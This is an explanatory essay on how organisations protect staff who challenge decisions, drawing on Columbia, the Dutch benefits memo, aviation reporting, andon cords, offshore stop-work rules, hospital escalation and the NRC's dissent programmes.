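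A program called Crater, which made no decisions itself, estimated that the debris had gone deeper than the thickness of the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. Engineers discounted the estimate, partly because Crater had overestimated damage in earlier tests, but the debris in those tests was hundreds of times smaller. They had in effect overridden an alarming output, and they needed photographs to find out whether they had been right.

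They asked three different managers:

- On 17 January Bob Page, who chaired the group that had studied the film, asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager at Kennedy Space Center.
- On 21 January Bob White, a manager at the contractor United Space Alliance, asked Lambert Austin, who ran shuttle systems integration at Johnson Space Center.
- On the same day Rodney Rocha, co-chair of the Debris Assessment Team, e-mailed Paul Shack, a manager in Johnson's engineering directorate, asking whether NASA could "petition (beg) for outside agency assistance".

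The three seemingly separate routes all depended on Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team. By the morning of 22 January, Hale and Austin had both called the Defense Department, and the military had begun to prepare. Austin then told Ham. She asked several senior colleagues whether they had a "requirement" for images, and they said no. NASA cancelled its request within 90 minutes of making it. The board found that Ham never directly asked the Debris Assessment Team, even though it was analysing the strike.

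Ham told reporters that she never received a formal request for images (Harwood, 2003, *Ham overcome by emotion when describing anguish*). She also said that she had spent much of 22 January trying unsuccessfully to find out who wanted them (The New York Times, 2003). The board believes that Austin probably did mention White's call and the concerns behind it. Either way, Ham could end all three requests without hearing the engineers' reasons.

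Ham also had a stake in the answer. She was due to help manage the next shuttle launch, which NASA would have had to delay if its case for flying despite foam losses proved unsound. In an e-mail on 21 January she called that case "lousy". The board took this as a sign that her attention had moved from the danger *Columbia* faced to what the strike might mean for later flights.

Rocha's team thought its own request had been refused, though the cancellation was partly a response to the other requests. A contractor's manager had said NASA would seek images only if there was a "mandatory need". Team members did not know exactly what that meant, and without images they could not prove the damage was serious enough to justify taking any. Rocha wrote an e-mail calling the decision "wrong (and bordering on irresponsible)". He showed a colleague a printout but never sent the e-mail, and later said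 he had not wanted to bypass the chain of command. Other team members told the board they had expected ridicule from managers and peers if they pressed the point.

On 23 January Barbara Conte, who worked in mission operations, offered to pursue the request through her own directorate. Rocha declined because he believed the same shuttle managers would still have to support it. Conte and a colleague raised Rocha's concern anyway with a flight director, who checked with another member of Ham's circle and wrote, "I consider it to be a dead issue." A manager at NASA headquarters also contacted the agency's most senior safety official, who deferred to shuttle management. The extra routes did not make success more likely, because the people at the end of each one deferred to the managers who had already refused.

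The engineers' doubts also weakened as they were passed up to management. On 24 January the Debris Assessment Team presented its findings to a room so full that some people stood in the hallway. The team reported that its analysis showed no threat to the shuttle's safe return but stressed how uncertain the analysis was. An hour later Don McCormack, who had heard the briefing, summarised it aloud for Ham's team without the charts. He mentioned "a lot of uncertainty", but the discussion quickly turned to whether the damage would mean repairs after landing. The official minutes did not mention the foam strike.

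*Columbia* broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts. Rocha himself had written on 26 January, after the final calculations, that there was no safety issue for the return, so managers did not simply silence engineers who knew what was coming. Furniss reported during the inquiry that nobody knew whether images would have changed the outcome. But without them, the engineers never got the evidence that could have corrected their analysis.

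The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *The Accident's Organizational Causes* (2003) concluded that NASA's claim that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of a problem did not reflect reality. A rule against retaliation might have encouraged Rocha to send his e-mail, but it would not have given him anyone else to send it to. NASA later adopted a formal dissent procedure. In Senate testimony published by SpaceRef, NASA's head, Sean O'Keefe, also said he had asked for images of every future mission. When images are routine, engineers don't need a manager to approve a request for them.

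### The Dutch benefits memo

Sandra Palmen's warning got past her immediate superiors within a day but then went no higher. She was a legal coordinator at Toeslagen, the benefits department of the Dutch tax authority. The department had stopped childcare benefit for about 300 parents who used the same childminding agency. Much of the department's work was automated, but this case began with reports from municipal health services, and people decided to stop the payments. The case is therefore evidence about what happens to an internal warning, not about why staff defer to software.

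On 8 March 2017 the Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, ruled for one of the parents. PwC's *Reconstructie en tijdlijn van het ‘memo-Palmen’* (2021), a reconstruction that the finance ministry commissioned from the accounting firm, describes the memo Palmen wrote in response, which it dates to 10 March. Palmen wrote that the department had used the wrong legal ground to stop the payments, had left parents' objections unanswered for two years and had acted reprehensibly. She advised it to uphold the parents' complaint and offer compensation, and asked how the management team had come to think an appeal was a good idea. She was therefore criticising the people who would decide what to do with her memo.

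On 13 March Palmen sent the memo to the management team member she reported to, who passed it to a colleague. The colleague was alarmed and wanted the director to see it at once, but asked for one change. Palmen had written that nobody had involved her in the decision to appeal and that she would have advised against it. The new sentence was an admission that the department could or should have chosen differently. It left out the fact that the department had not consulted Palmen, its own legal coordinator.

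The director received the memo that evening, and the management team discussed it the next day. He did not take it to his superior, the director-general of the tax authority. He told PwC that he had wanted to wait for the findings of the National Ombudsman, who was already investigating the case.

The managers did act on the memo by setting up a working group to negotiate with a lawyer who represented some of the parents. The lawyer wanted one settlement for all her clients, while the department insisted that parents first supply proof of their claims, and the talks failed. The group had also rejected the kind of settlement that Palmen proposed, because parents would have had to give up their right to appeal. That is a reasonable objection, but the parents got neither Palmen's remedy nor the settlement the managers had tried to negotiate.

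Palmen left in May 2017. According to Nextens, a Dutch tax publisher, the department had hired her to advise the management team directly and independently. But around the start of 2017, the team decided to place her role inside one of its divisions. PwC lists her disagreement with this decision as one reason she left.

The memo was hard to find. It had no date, addressee or signature, and nobody had sent it to the management team's secretary for filing. PwC found no sign that it left the department before June 2019. In August 2020 Palmen sent it to an official who was collecting documents for a parliamentary inquiry into the benefits scandal. The official did not pass it on, because the inquiry had asked for documents that had reached the deputy director-general or someone higher. The memo had never got that far, so the director's decision not to send it up in 2017 helped keep it from the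 inquiry. Members of parliament obtained it in October 2020 after finding a reference to it in a draft fact sheet.

In written answers to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, the government agreed that following the advice could have spared the 300 or so parents a great deal of suffering. A second route might not have been enough, however. The Ombudsman published similar criticism in August 2017, and the department and the lawyer still could not agree. The government first told parliament in June 2019 that it was working towards a solution for the parents. A second route can get an objection to someone new, but that person must also be willing and able to change the decision.

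### What a gatekeeper is good for

After NASA cancelled the request for images, one of its liaison officers wrote to thank the military for its quick response and asked it to insist on "official channels" in future. The officer explained that these channels were meant to keep unchecked requests from getting people worked up about possible problems. The reasoning is sound, although this request turned out to be a bad example, because most organisations receive far more objections than they should act on and someone has to sort them.

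Without enough sorting, unfounded objections from staff use up managers' attention, just as false alarms from machines use up staff time. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, told Scientific American that about half of the alerts from a central monitoring team are false. Staff must check each one, which takes them away from patients they already know to be at high risk. Kaiser said that it tests its systems rigorously and that decisions remain with care teams.

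A second route lets more of these through. Suppose staff raise 1,000 objections, 100 of them valid, and each gatekeeper accepts half of the valid ones and a tenth of the invalid ones. As before, the gatekeepers judge independently and staff try every available route.

| Arrangement | Valid objections accepted | Unfounded objections accepted | Share of accepted objections that are valid |
|---|---|---|---|
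| One gatekeeper | 50 | 90 | 36% |
| Two independent routes | 75 | 171 | 30% |
| Three gatekeepers in a row | 12.5 | 0.9 | 93% |

The second route corrects 25 more wrong decisions but also accepts 81 more unfounded objections. Leaving aside review time, it is worth adding if the benefit of correcting a wrong decision is more than about 3.2 times the harm of accepting an unfounded objection. For *Columbia*, the harm from unnecessary photographs would have been some interrupted science experiments. For a routine benefits decision that the office can easily reverse later, the second route may not be worth adding. An organisation can keep much of the benefit of filtering by opening the second route only for serious or irreversible harm.

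The table also suggests why senior managers may be content with a long chain. Nearly every objection that reaches them through three gatekeepers is valid, so the filter seems to work well, but they don't see the about 87 valid objections it stopped.

Expertise is another good reason to have a gatekeeper. A doctor usually knows more about sepsis than a nurse does, though the nurse may know the patient better. Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, advises hospitals to ask nurses first and, if a doctor disagrees, to "believe the nurse, because they know what's really happening". An expert may also not understand every part of the problem. The shuttle managers relied on Calvin Schomburg, who knew the tiles well but was no expert on the carbon panels along the front edge of the wing, which the foam may have hit. A second route keeps the expertise if the other reviewer is also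 qualified, and it can add knowledge if the two have different specialities. But it takes up more of experts' time, and a small office may not have a second expert.

Consistency is harder to keep with two reviewers. They may treat similar claimants differently, and staff may learn which of them is more lenient. If the organisation settles this by giving one person the final word on every case, it recreates the single point of escalation. Instead, it could give both reviewers the same written criteria and let them read each other's reasons in closed cases. In an open case, the second reviewer should see the evidence and the original objection, in the objector's own words, before learning what the first reviewer decided.

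## What makes a challenge protected

Full protection has seven parts, each of which addresses a different failure. For example, a second reviewer can reconsider the caseworker's objection but has no say in her next appraisal. A ban on retaliation may protect her in that appraisal, but it doesn't require anyone to read the objection.

| Part | Failure it repairs |
|---|---|
| A ban on retaliation, with a real penalty | A manager can punish an objector at no cost to himself |
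| A burden of proof on the employer | The objector cannot prove why she got a poor appraisal |
| Confidentiality or anonymity | Colleagues shun her in ways that no ban covers |
| A second route | One gatekeeper can end the objection |
| A duty to answer by a deadline | Nobody reads the objection, and staff conclude that objecting is futile |
| A power to pause the decision | The harm occurs before anyone has considered the objection |
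| Safety for people who were wrong in good faith | Only people who feel certain dare to object |

In the inequality *p* × *b* > *c*, the ban, the burden of proof, confidentiality and safety for honest mistakes lower *c*, the cost of objecting. The second route and the duty to answer raise *p*, the chance of success. The power to pause preserves *b*, the value of success, because an emergency payment helps a woman in a refuge much less if it arrives two months late.

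How well the ban works depends heavily on who has the burden of proof. Suppose a manager would gain 5 by driving out a critic and would lose 20 if a tribunal found that he had retaliated. If the critic has to prove the manager's motive and would succeed one time in ten, he can expect to lose 2, which is less than he would gain. If he has to prove that he would have treated her the same way without the objection, and would fail half the time, he can expect to lose 10, which is more than he would gain. But a manager with an honest reason for a poor appraisal may also fail to prove it, and some managers will stop criticising anyone who has ever objected.

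A ban also has to define what it forbids. The US rule protecting surface mining employees, eCFR's *Protection of Employees*, covers firing, suspension, transfer, demotion and cuts in pay or benefits, as well as threats of reprisal and promises of benefits. Promises belong on the list because an employer can buy silence with a bonus. But a ban can't make colleagues trust someone they consider a troublemaker, so the best protection against their distrust is to keep the person's name from them.

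With confidentiality, at least one person knows who objected and withholds the name from everyone else, while with anonymity nobody knows. Anonymity better protects the objector from being identified, but a reviewer may be unable to ask her questions, and if she is mistreated anyway, she will struggle to show that her employer knew she had objected. Neither works well in a small office. If only one caseworker handles the refuge's files, an objection about five of its residents identifies her.

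A duty to answer needs a deadline as well as reasons. Under a US mine-safety rule, reproduced by CustomsMobile, a person can ask for a review when an inspector refuses to issue a citation or order. The district manager must give that person written reasons for the outcome, but the rule sets no fixed deadline, only "as soon thereafter as possible". A benefits office could give managers ten working days to answer an objection and send any unanswered one straight to the second reviewer, so that managers could not end an objection by ignoring it.

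What counts as a pause depends on what the software has already done. On an assembly line or a drilling rig, a pause means stopping work. In the benefits office, the software has already stopped the payment, so changing nothing would prolong the harm. A pause there would lift the hold temporarily, perhaps by paying the claimant enough for food while someone reads the file. If the score turned out to be right, the office would lose that partial payment.

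### Just culture and aviation's reporting system

Protection for people who were wrong in good faith comes from the idea of just culture. An employer with a just culture punishes someone who knowingly took an unjustified risk, but not someone who made a slip that any competent colleague might have made.

American aviation has a detailed system for protecting people who report errors. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates pilots and can fine them or suspend their certificates, so a pilot who reports her own error to the FAA is telling the agency that can punish her. The FAA set up a voluntary reporting programme in April 1975, and that August it agreed that NASA, which has no such power over pilots, would receive the reports instead.

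The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes the procedure. Anyone, including pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics, can send NASA a form with a detachable strip that carries the sender's name and contact details. NASA first checks whether the report concerns a crime or an accident. If it does not, NASA can use the strip to contact the sender with questions. Staff then stamp the strip with the time and return it as a receipt, keeping no copy. They also delete anything else that could identify the people involved, which leaves the sender close to anonymous. According to the FAA, nobody has breached confidentiality since NASA took over the program.

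The FAA may not use these reports to punish anyone, except for information about crimes or accidents. It can still learn of a violation from another source, and in that case the pilot's receipt becomes valuable. The FAA may still find that she broke a rule, but it will not fine her or suspend her certificate if she meets four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that she lacks the competence to fly.
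- No FAA enforcement action has found a violation by her in the previous five years.
- She sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when she knew or should have known about it.

The immunity is therefore narrow. NASA warns people not to send it reports of accidents or crimes, because it forwards those with the names attached. The immunity also covers only inadvertent mistakes, such as misreading an altitude, so it doesn't protect a pilot who knows the limit and climbs past it. The word "inadvertent" causes enough difficulty that the pilots' association AOPA has published a legal article on it, *NASA's potentially complicating caveat*.

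A benefits office that copied these conditions would leave most mistaken overrides unprotected. A caseworker who releases money to a fraudster does so deliberately, because she mistakenly believes the claimant. The office would instead have to ask whether she honestly believed the score was wrong and whether something in the file supported her. Releasing the payment without opening the file would be reckless. The office would also have to remove or at least narrow the exclusion for accidents, because a caseworker mainly needs protection after the office has lost money, whereas a pilot can report a near miss before anyone is hurt.

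NASA's system also cannot affect a decision that is still open. A mechanic can use it to report a confusing maintenance procedure, but not to ground tonight's flight.

### The andon cord

Stop authority is the strongest form of protected challenge because the objection takes effect before anyone has approved it. Its best-known example is the andon cord, a rope above a car assembly line that any worker can pull on noticing a problem. (Some plants use a button.) People often describe it as a way for one worker to halt a whole factory. Lean Blog's *No, One Toyota Worker Can't Stop the Whole Factory* (2026), which draws on a handbook by Jeffrey Liker and David Meier, corrects this account. At Toyota, the process runs as follows:

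1. A worker notices something wrong, such as a part that will not fit, and pulls the cord.
2. An alarm sounds, and a light shows the team leader which station needs help.
3. The line keeps moving towards the next "fixed position", the point where one complete job ends. The leader has perhaps 5 to 30 seconds.
4. If the leader and the worker solve the problem in that time, the leader pulls the cord again and the line never stops.
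5. If they do not, the line stops at the fixed position, when workers are between tasks and so less likely to make new mistakes.

Even then, only one segment of the line stops. Small stocks of cars at the bends provide up to about ten minutes of work, which keeps the next segment going. Lean Blog's *Thirty Years Later, "Keep the Line Running" Is Still the Message* (2026) adds a sixth step, learning from the problem rather than only restarting production.

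The fifth step is the main difference from the benefits office, where the hold stays in place if the manager ignores the caseworker's request. On the assembly line, the line stops if the team leader ignores the signal, so a manager has to act to keep production going. The worker therefore does not need to persuade anyone that her concern deserves attention.

This arrangement is expensive. Lean Blog's *Andon Cords at the Toyota Takaota Plant* (2012) describes a visit to a Japanese factory that had, on average, one team leader for every eight workers. Workers pulled the cords almost constantly, but the visitors saw the line stop only once. Most problems took the leader seconds to resolve or turned out not to be problems. If a plant installed cords without enough leaders, either the line would stop all the time or workers would learn that pulling the cord doesn't bring help.

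Pulling the cord is not anonymous, because the light identifies the worker's station. Lean Blog's *What Toyota's 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026) points out that pulling the cord has an immediate downside that is linked to the worker's name, while a defect she lets through turns up later and somewhere else. The same imbalance discourages the caseworker. Toyota seems to reduce it partly through the frequency of pulls, because colleagues learn little about a person from a pull when everybody pulls the cord.

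In 2007 the BBC News article *The triumph of lean production* reported that workers at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, pulled the cord about 2,000 times a week, while workers at Ford's new truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan, pulled it twice a week. The BBC blamed the difference on "generations of mistrust between shop-floor workers and managers". The two plants may have differed in size and in what workers used the cord for, but it is very unlikely that Ford's plant had only a thousandth as many problems as Toyota's.

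Liker gave Lean Blog a more complicated explanation. Ford had worked with former Toyota staff for a couple of years and had created a team leader role to respond when workers pulled the cord. Ford's finance department then told the plant that it would compare the plant's costs with those of a sister plant without team leaders, and might abolish the role if it did not prove worthwhile. Liker thinks the old culture prevailed, but that Ford's approach could have worked with more time. In this account, nobody threatened workers for pulling the cord, but the company put in doubt whether team leaders would remain to respond when they did.

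### Stop-work rules and the Deepwater Horizon survey

The US offshore rule gives a worker more immediate power than the andon cord does, because work must stop at once, but it applies only where danger is imminent. It also requires stop-work training for new personnel and a review of the procedures at every safety meeting. In 2016, the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which investigates industrial accidents, criticised the rule in the fourth volume of its report on the Macondo blowout.

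That blowout destroyed the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010 and killed 11 people. BP, which was drilling the well, and Transocean, which owned the rig, already had programmes that let any employee call for work to stop.

About a month earlier, the inspection company Lloyd's Register had surveyed safety culture on the rig, on three others and at Transocean's Houston headquarters. CNN's *Study: Deepwater Horizon workers were afraid to report safety issues* (Chernoff, 2010) quotes the survey's summary, in which only 46.3 per cent of participants felt they could report, without fear of reprisal, a risky situation that their own actions had caused. Energy Voice, a trade publication, puts the share who feared reprisals at about 54 per cent on Deepwater Horizon and 43 per cent across the four rigs. The 54 per cent is probably everyone outside the 46.3 per cent,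 so it may include people who were merely unsure. Nearly 40 per cent of the workers interviewed on the four rigs said the company usually investigated problems only to assign blame.

Other answers were more encouraging. According to Government Executive's *Fear Kills* (2010), almost everyone felt able to raise safety concerns and expected action if the matter was "within the immediate control of the rig". Workers seem to have been much more comfortable pointing out a hazard the crew could fix than admitting a mistake of their own, such as dropping a tool. A stop-work rule does little for someone who is afraid to report their own mistake, but a just culture could help.

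The survey does not show that fear caused the blowout, and ignorance of hazards may also have mattered. Most front-line workers said they were comfortable identifying hazards, but the CSB notes that supervisors and rig leaders were less sure of this. One of them said that "they don't know what they don't know".

The CSB also objects that the offshore rule gives workers the "responsibility" as well as the authority to stop dangerous work, so an employer could blame them after an accident for not stopping it. In the threshold model, the risk of blame raises *a*, the penalty for letting an error through, and should lead to more stops. But the model assumes that the worker has already judged how likely an error is. The CSB warns that workers may try to ignore certain activities so that nobody can fault them later. A worker who does this never judges the likelihood of an error, and so never weighs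 *a* in deciding whether to stop the work.

Britain and Norway avoid this problem by giving safety representatives powers without a matching duty. Workers, including contractors' staff, elect these representatives. Under British regulations, a representative's functions impose no duty on them. In Norway, a representative can halt dangerous work without being liable for any loss this causes the company.

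Contractors' staff matter because they do most of the work offshore. They made up 118 of the 126 people on Deepwater Horizon. An operator can often send a contractor's employee home without formally dismissing anyone. In November 2012 an explosion killed workers on a Black Elk Energy platform, where all 24 people present worked for contractors. Federal investigators noted that the workers had not stopped the work because they feared losing their jobs. The government adopted its stop-work rule five months later, so the case shows the fear that the rule had to overcome but doesn't test the rule itself. The CSB later said that offshore workers had "very limited protection from retaliation" and that Congress might have to change the law.

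Offshore workers, like office staff, may hear mainly about the objections that ended badly. One speaker at a National Academies workshop said that people talk about workers who lose their jobs for stopping work, but "you never hear about the people who don't".

Employers could measure stops, but they would have to decide what counts as a stop. Havinga, Bancroft and Rae (2021), in *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?*, watched staff at a water utility and found that they stopped work often and treated this as unremarkable. They were usually deciding how to do a job, and written procedures rarely prompted the stops. A log of formal stops would miss nearly all of them, so an empty log is as ambiguous as a low override rate.

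*We can stop work, but then nothing gets done* (Weber, MacGregor and colleagues, 2018) likewise concludes that stopping takes more than individual willingness, and that the authority to stop needs a supporting environment. The United Steelworkers, an American union, tries to secure some of that support by contract. Its guide, *Bargaining for Stop Work Authority to Prevent Injuries and Save Lives* (Sallman and Engler, 2022), defines the authority as a right to stop work until the hazard has been "thoroughly investigated and abated". The guide takes its inspiration from a process at Shell's refinery in Norco, Louisiana. The federal rule leaves the restart to one person's judgement, whereas the union's definition would require someone to investigate the worker's concern and deal with the hazard first, which comes closer to a duty to answer.

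### Stopping the line in hospitals

Some hospitals have borrowed the phrase "stop the line" for programmes that invite staff to halt unsafe care, but it is easier to copy the phrase than to provide a team leader who responds to the calls. Mark Graban, who writes Lean Blog, has seen a hospital send these calls to an email inbox or to a phone line that sometimes went to voicemail.

Sur, Besa and colleagues (2025) describe a more serious attempt in *Implementation and survey evaluation of a new safety concern escalation pathway*. At a 691-bed American hospital, nurses and pharmacists urged a cardiologist not to give a patient dofetilide, a heart drug, because the patient's heart tracing showed it would be dangerous. The cardiologist insisted, and the patient developed a life-threatening heart rhythm. The staff had seen the error and spoken up emphatically, so neither automation bias nor silence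 explains the harm. In its review, the hospital blamed the lack of a clear way for nurses to take the matter further in time.

The hospital then drew up a list of senior people whom staff could phone in turn, and trained its nursing units to use it. A survey of about 1,400 nursing staff began a year later. Only about 9 per cent responded, and they may have been the most interested. Of 128 respondents, 89 had worried that a clinician's actions could harm a patient, and 48 of the 89 had hesitated because they did not know whom to contact beyond the clinician and their own supervisor. Thirty-four said they had already used the list, but more than a third had never heard of it.

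Missing phone numbers may have limited its use. The copies displayed at nursing stations left them out, and only managers and supervisors had them. A nurse who wanted to bypass her supervisor might therefore have had to ask that supervisor for the number. Two respondents mentioned fear of retaliation in their comments. One added that a recent objection had led to no retaliation, which made her trust the clinician more.

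### Whether training changes behaviour

Hospitals more often address the problem by training staff to speak up. In a randomised trial in Boston, reported in *Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room* (Raemer et al., 2016), 35 practising anaesthetists took a 50-minute workshop before a simulated operation and 36 took it afterwards. Each simulation called for three challenges, one each to a surgeon, a nurse and a fellow anaesthetist. Videos showed no statistically significant difference between the groups on any of the three. The trial was small enough to miss a modest improvement, but unlike a survey, it measured what people did.

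An earlier study by Pian-Smith and colleagues found that anaesthetists spoke up better after a workshop. But the researchers had told the anaesthetists to expect chances to practise, according to *A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions* (2020). People who know an exercise is about speaking up have an obvious reason to speak up during it.

Training can also increase people's stated willingness to speak up more easily than their sense of safety. *Influences of Infection Prevention and Control Practices for Transmissible Infections* (2026) summarises a Swiss trial by Stutz and colleagues, in which 54 operating-room staff trained in a simulation and 31 watched a video. The simulation group reported more willingness to speak up, but neither kind of training significantly improved psychological safety.

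A senior person's behaviour had a much larger effect in *Influence of surgeon behavior on trainee willingness to speak up* (2014). Fifty-five medical students assisted at a simulated operation after learning to burn tissue before cutting it. The surgeon encouraged a randomly chosen group with lines such as "Your opinion is important" and discouraged the rest with lines such as "Do what I say. Save questions for next time." The surgeon then told every student to cut without burning. In the encouraged group, 23 of 28 (82 per cent) questioned the instruction and did not cut, compared with 8 of 27 (30 per cent) in the discouraged group.

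All the students had learned the same technique, so the difference came from the surgeon. No group worked with a neutral surgeon, so the trial cannot separate the benefit of encouragement from the harm of discouragement. The students' careers also did not depend on the surgeon, and a real trainee might discount encouraging words from a surgeon known for holding grudges.

Training alone has not reliably changed behaviour. Jones, Blake and colleagues (2021), in *Interventions promoting employee "speaking-up" within healthcare workplaces*, reviewed 34 studies, half of which dealt with workplace training, and most had inconclusive results. Existing hierarchies and relationships could undo an intervention. Lainidi, Kheddache Jendeby and colleagues (2023), in *An integrative systematic review of employee silence and voice in healthcare*, likewise attribute disappointing results to an unsupportive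 culture. Training may still teach an employee how to word an objection or which dangers to look for, but it does not limit her employer's power to punish her or make the person she talks to more likely to listen.

### Three hard cases

An objector who is repeatedly wrong takes up other people's time, and her colleagues will lose patience. According to Lean Blog, the real test of the andon cord is how a supervisor reacts when a worker has been wrong twice in a row. But a run of mistakes is weaker evidence against her than it looks. The employer in the threshold model wanted staff to override even outputs with a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. A caseworker who overrides ten such outputs has about a 35 per cent chance of being wrong every time.

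Forty in a row would be different, since the chance of that is about 1.5 per cent. The employer could then reasonably conclude that she judges files badly. It could retrain her, or require a colleague's agreement before she pauses another decision, while still answering her objections and not punishing her for them. It should also check how many errors her quieter colleagues have let through, because if it counts only mistaken overrides, the person who never objects will always have the best record.

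In the second case, the caseworker has a grudge against the manager who introduced the fraud model, because he once refused her a promotion. She searches for the model's errors partly to embarrass him, and finds the five refuge files. Her motive does not change the scores, and the women need the money just as much. She should keep her protection as long as she believes what she reports, and lose it if she knowingly invents or distorts evidence.

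"Good faith" can mean an honest belief or a pure motive, and a protection policy should specify that it means an honest belief. If motive counted, an employer accused of retaliation could defend itself by investigating the objector's character. People a manager had already treated badly would be the easiest to discredit, although they may know the most about that manager. A grudge is still a good reason to check the objector's evidence independently and to let the manager reply. An objection also does not excuse unrelated misconduct, so the employer could discipline an objector for falsifying working hours as it would anyone else.

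The third case is harder. After two months without an answer, the caseworker emails the five complete files to a journalist. She is right about the scores, but she has broken a confidentiality rule that protects the women she was trying to help. The files contain the address of the refuge, and a violent former partner could use it to find one of the women.

Being right in her objection does not settle whether her disclosure was justified. That depends on whether she needed to reveal so much, whom she told, and whether the internal routes had failed. She could have blacked out the names and the address without weakening her point, and it would have been safer to give the files to a regulator than to a journalist. The missed deadline counts in her favour, but it does not explain why she left the address in. The aviation rules would not protect her from a penalty, because she acted deliberately.

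The office could therefore discipline her for exposing the address, but it would still have to show that it was not punishing her for objecting. Its treatment of other staff would be good evidence. If it gave a written warning to a colleague who carelessly sent files to a stranger, but dismisses her, it needs to explain why, perhaps by pointing to the greater danger to the women. A confidentiality rule against showing any file to outsiders, even a regulator, would be a poor basis for discipline, because staff could not include proof when they reported a fault in the model. The office must also correct the five wrong scores, whatever it decides about her.

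## Dissent channels outside the chain of command

The caseworker who emailed the refuge files to a journalist had waited two months for an answer from her office. A dissent channel would have given her another internal route. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian reactors, has run such channels for decades. NASA built one after it lost the space shuttle *Columbia*, and the National Health Service (NHS) in England followed in 2016. Staff at all three mostly object to decisions that people made, so these channels are more useful for learning how to protect an objector than how to get staff to question software.

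### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission

At the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, someone who helped write or review a draft document can file a "non-concurrence", a formal refusal to agree to it. Once the agency has adopted a position, any employee or contractor who disagrees can file a formal objection called a differing professional opinion.

Neither procedure takes the decision away from the agency's managers. A non-concurrence stays with the managers who are approving the document. *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018), an internal review, reports that the responsible manager could sign the document before anyone had finished evaluating the objection, if there was a "compelling reason". A panel of colleagues reviews a differing professional opinion, but it only advises. Under the 2023 directive, the head of an office or region, or a deputy, decides and must give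 reasons. The objector can appeal to the executive director for operations, who runs the agency's staff, or in some cases to the commissioners.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Decision Making* describes a power plant that had badly damaged one of its emergency diesel generators. Its licence let the reactor run for 10 days with one generator unavailable, and the owner asked for 21 days and then 62. The NRC agreed, and staff filed differing professional opinions against the approval. The staff could nominate one member of the review panel, but the director of the office that licenses reactors made the final decision.

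The directive forbids reprisal by colleagues as well as managers. It also lets a manager or the programme's administrator stand in for an objector who wants to remain anonymous. Harrison considered confidentiality impractical for non-concurrences, presumably because everyone working on a document knows who refused to agree to it. Someone whose non-concurrence fails can still file an anonymous differing professional opinion, but colleagues will probably guess who wrote it.

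The 2023 directive set a goal of 135 business days, or about six months, for deciding a differing professional opinion, and another 77 for an appeal. In March 2026 the agency cut the goal for a first decision to 11 to 21 business days, as reported in Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). Non-concurrences had taken 59 business days and now have a goal of 11 to 15. Two trial cases took an average of 7.5 business days. To save time, the agency frees reviewers from their other work, refuses to re-examine settled issues, and decides how much effort to spend on each objection based on its importance to safety.

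Congress and the White House pressed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to become more efficient. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) recommended matching the response to an issue's safety significance and adding ways to settle disputes without escalating them.

Faster answers should help objectors too. An inspector general's review from 2000, *Review of NRC's Differing Professional View/Differing Professional Opinion Program*, found that some cases had gone on for years, and an answer about a broken generator is little use once the plant has repaired it. Ranking issues by how much they matter to safety is riskier, because the two sides often disagree about that. If the person doing the ranking shares the majority's low estimate of a danger, an engineer who disputes the estimate gets a less thorough review. The engineers who wanted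 pictures of *Columbia* had a similar problem, because they couldn't prove the pictures were necessary without having them.

Few people use either procedure. The NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* lists 19 differing professional opinions and 63 non-concurrences from 2014 to 2017. That is about 20 objections a year in an agency that makes thousands of decisions. In 2026 Mike King, the executive director for operations, put the number at about ten a year or fewer.

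It is much harder to establish how often an objection changes a decision. Harrison found that the agency's tracking systems could confirm complaints about delay but held no data on the other complaints. The people Harrison interviewed largely agreed that the procedures would be worth having even if they never changed a decision, because staff would still get a formal hearing. This is a respectable reason to keep the procedures, but an engineer who heard it might reasonably conclude that objecting is futile. Harrison also found that objectors were mainly concerned with whether the procedures worked, and the managers who decided cases with how long the procedures took.

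### What happened to the NRC's objectors

Two surveys of people who had used the procedures had very different results. NRC (2014) surveyed the 12 people who had filed differing professional opinions and still worked at the agency. Of the nine who replied, all said management had heard their views, eight felt fairly treated, seven thought the process had added value to the final decision, and six had received an award. But the survey did not include those who had left the agency, who may have been the unhappiest.

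The other survey covered non-concurrences. According to Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014), 75 per cent of participants reported poor performance reviews after objecting, 63 per cent felt excluded from work activities, and 25 per cent thought managers had passed them over for promotion. Only 32 per cent said their views had been fully considered before the decision. The three figures for harm may describe a small subgroup of participants, because six, five and two people out of eight would produce them, but no number out of eight would produce the 32 per cent.

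A study of reprisal that the NRC released in its *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018) reports that the inspector general had already examined the complaints about performance reviews. In several cases, the objector's rating fell in the period immediately after the objection, but the inspector general could not establish that the objection was the reason. The study found that the data did not conclusively show reprisal to be pervasive, but that the perception of it could keep people quiet.

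The agency blacked out the survey results in that study to protect respondents. In *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, Lochbaum (2018) reports obtaining an unredacted copy of one page. In the 2016 survey, every result for people who had filed differing professional opinions was either 100 or 0 per cent, and all of them reported a negative consequence. Lochbaum, a critic of the agency at the Union of Concerned Scientists, acknowledges that "all of them" could have been one person. Lochbaum's stronger argument, based on surveys of the whole staff, is that the NRC has intervened at nuclear plants where a smaller share of workers feared raising safety concerns than in its own offices.

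Those surveys suggest that staff came to feel safer speaking up in general but still distrusted the formal procedures. The share who thought it was safe to speak up at the NRC rose from 45 per cent in 1998 to 77 per cent in 2015. In the 2015 survey, about a third believed that using either procedure harmed a person's career, and about half did not know. Some 62 per cent were willing to use the procedures and about 15 per cent were not. Of those who were unwilling, 82 per cent gave fear of negative consequences as the reason.

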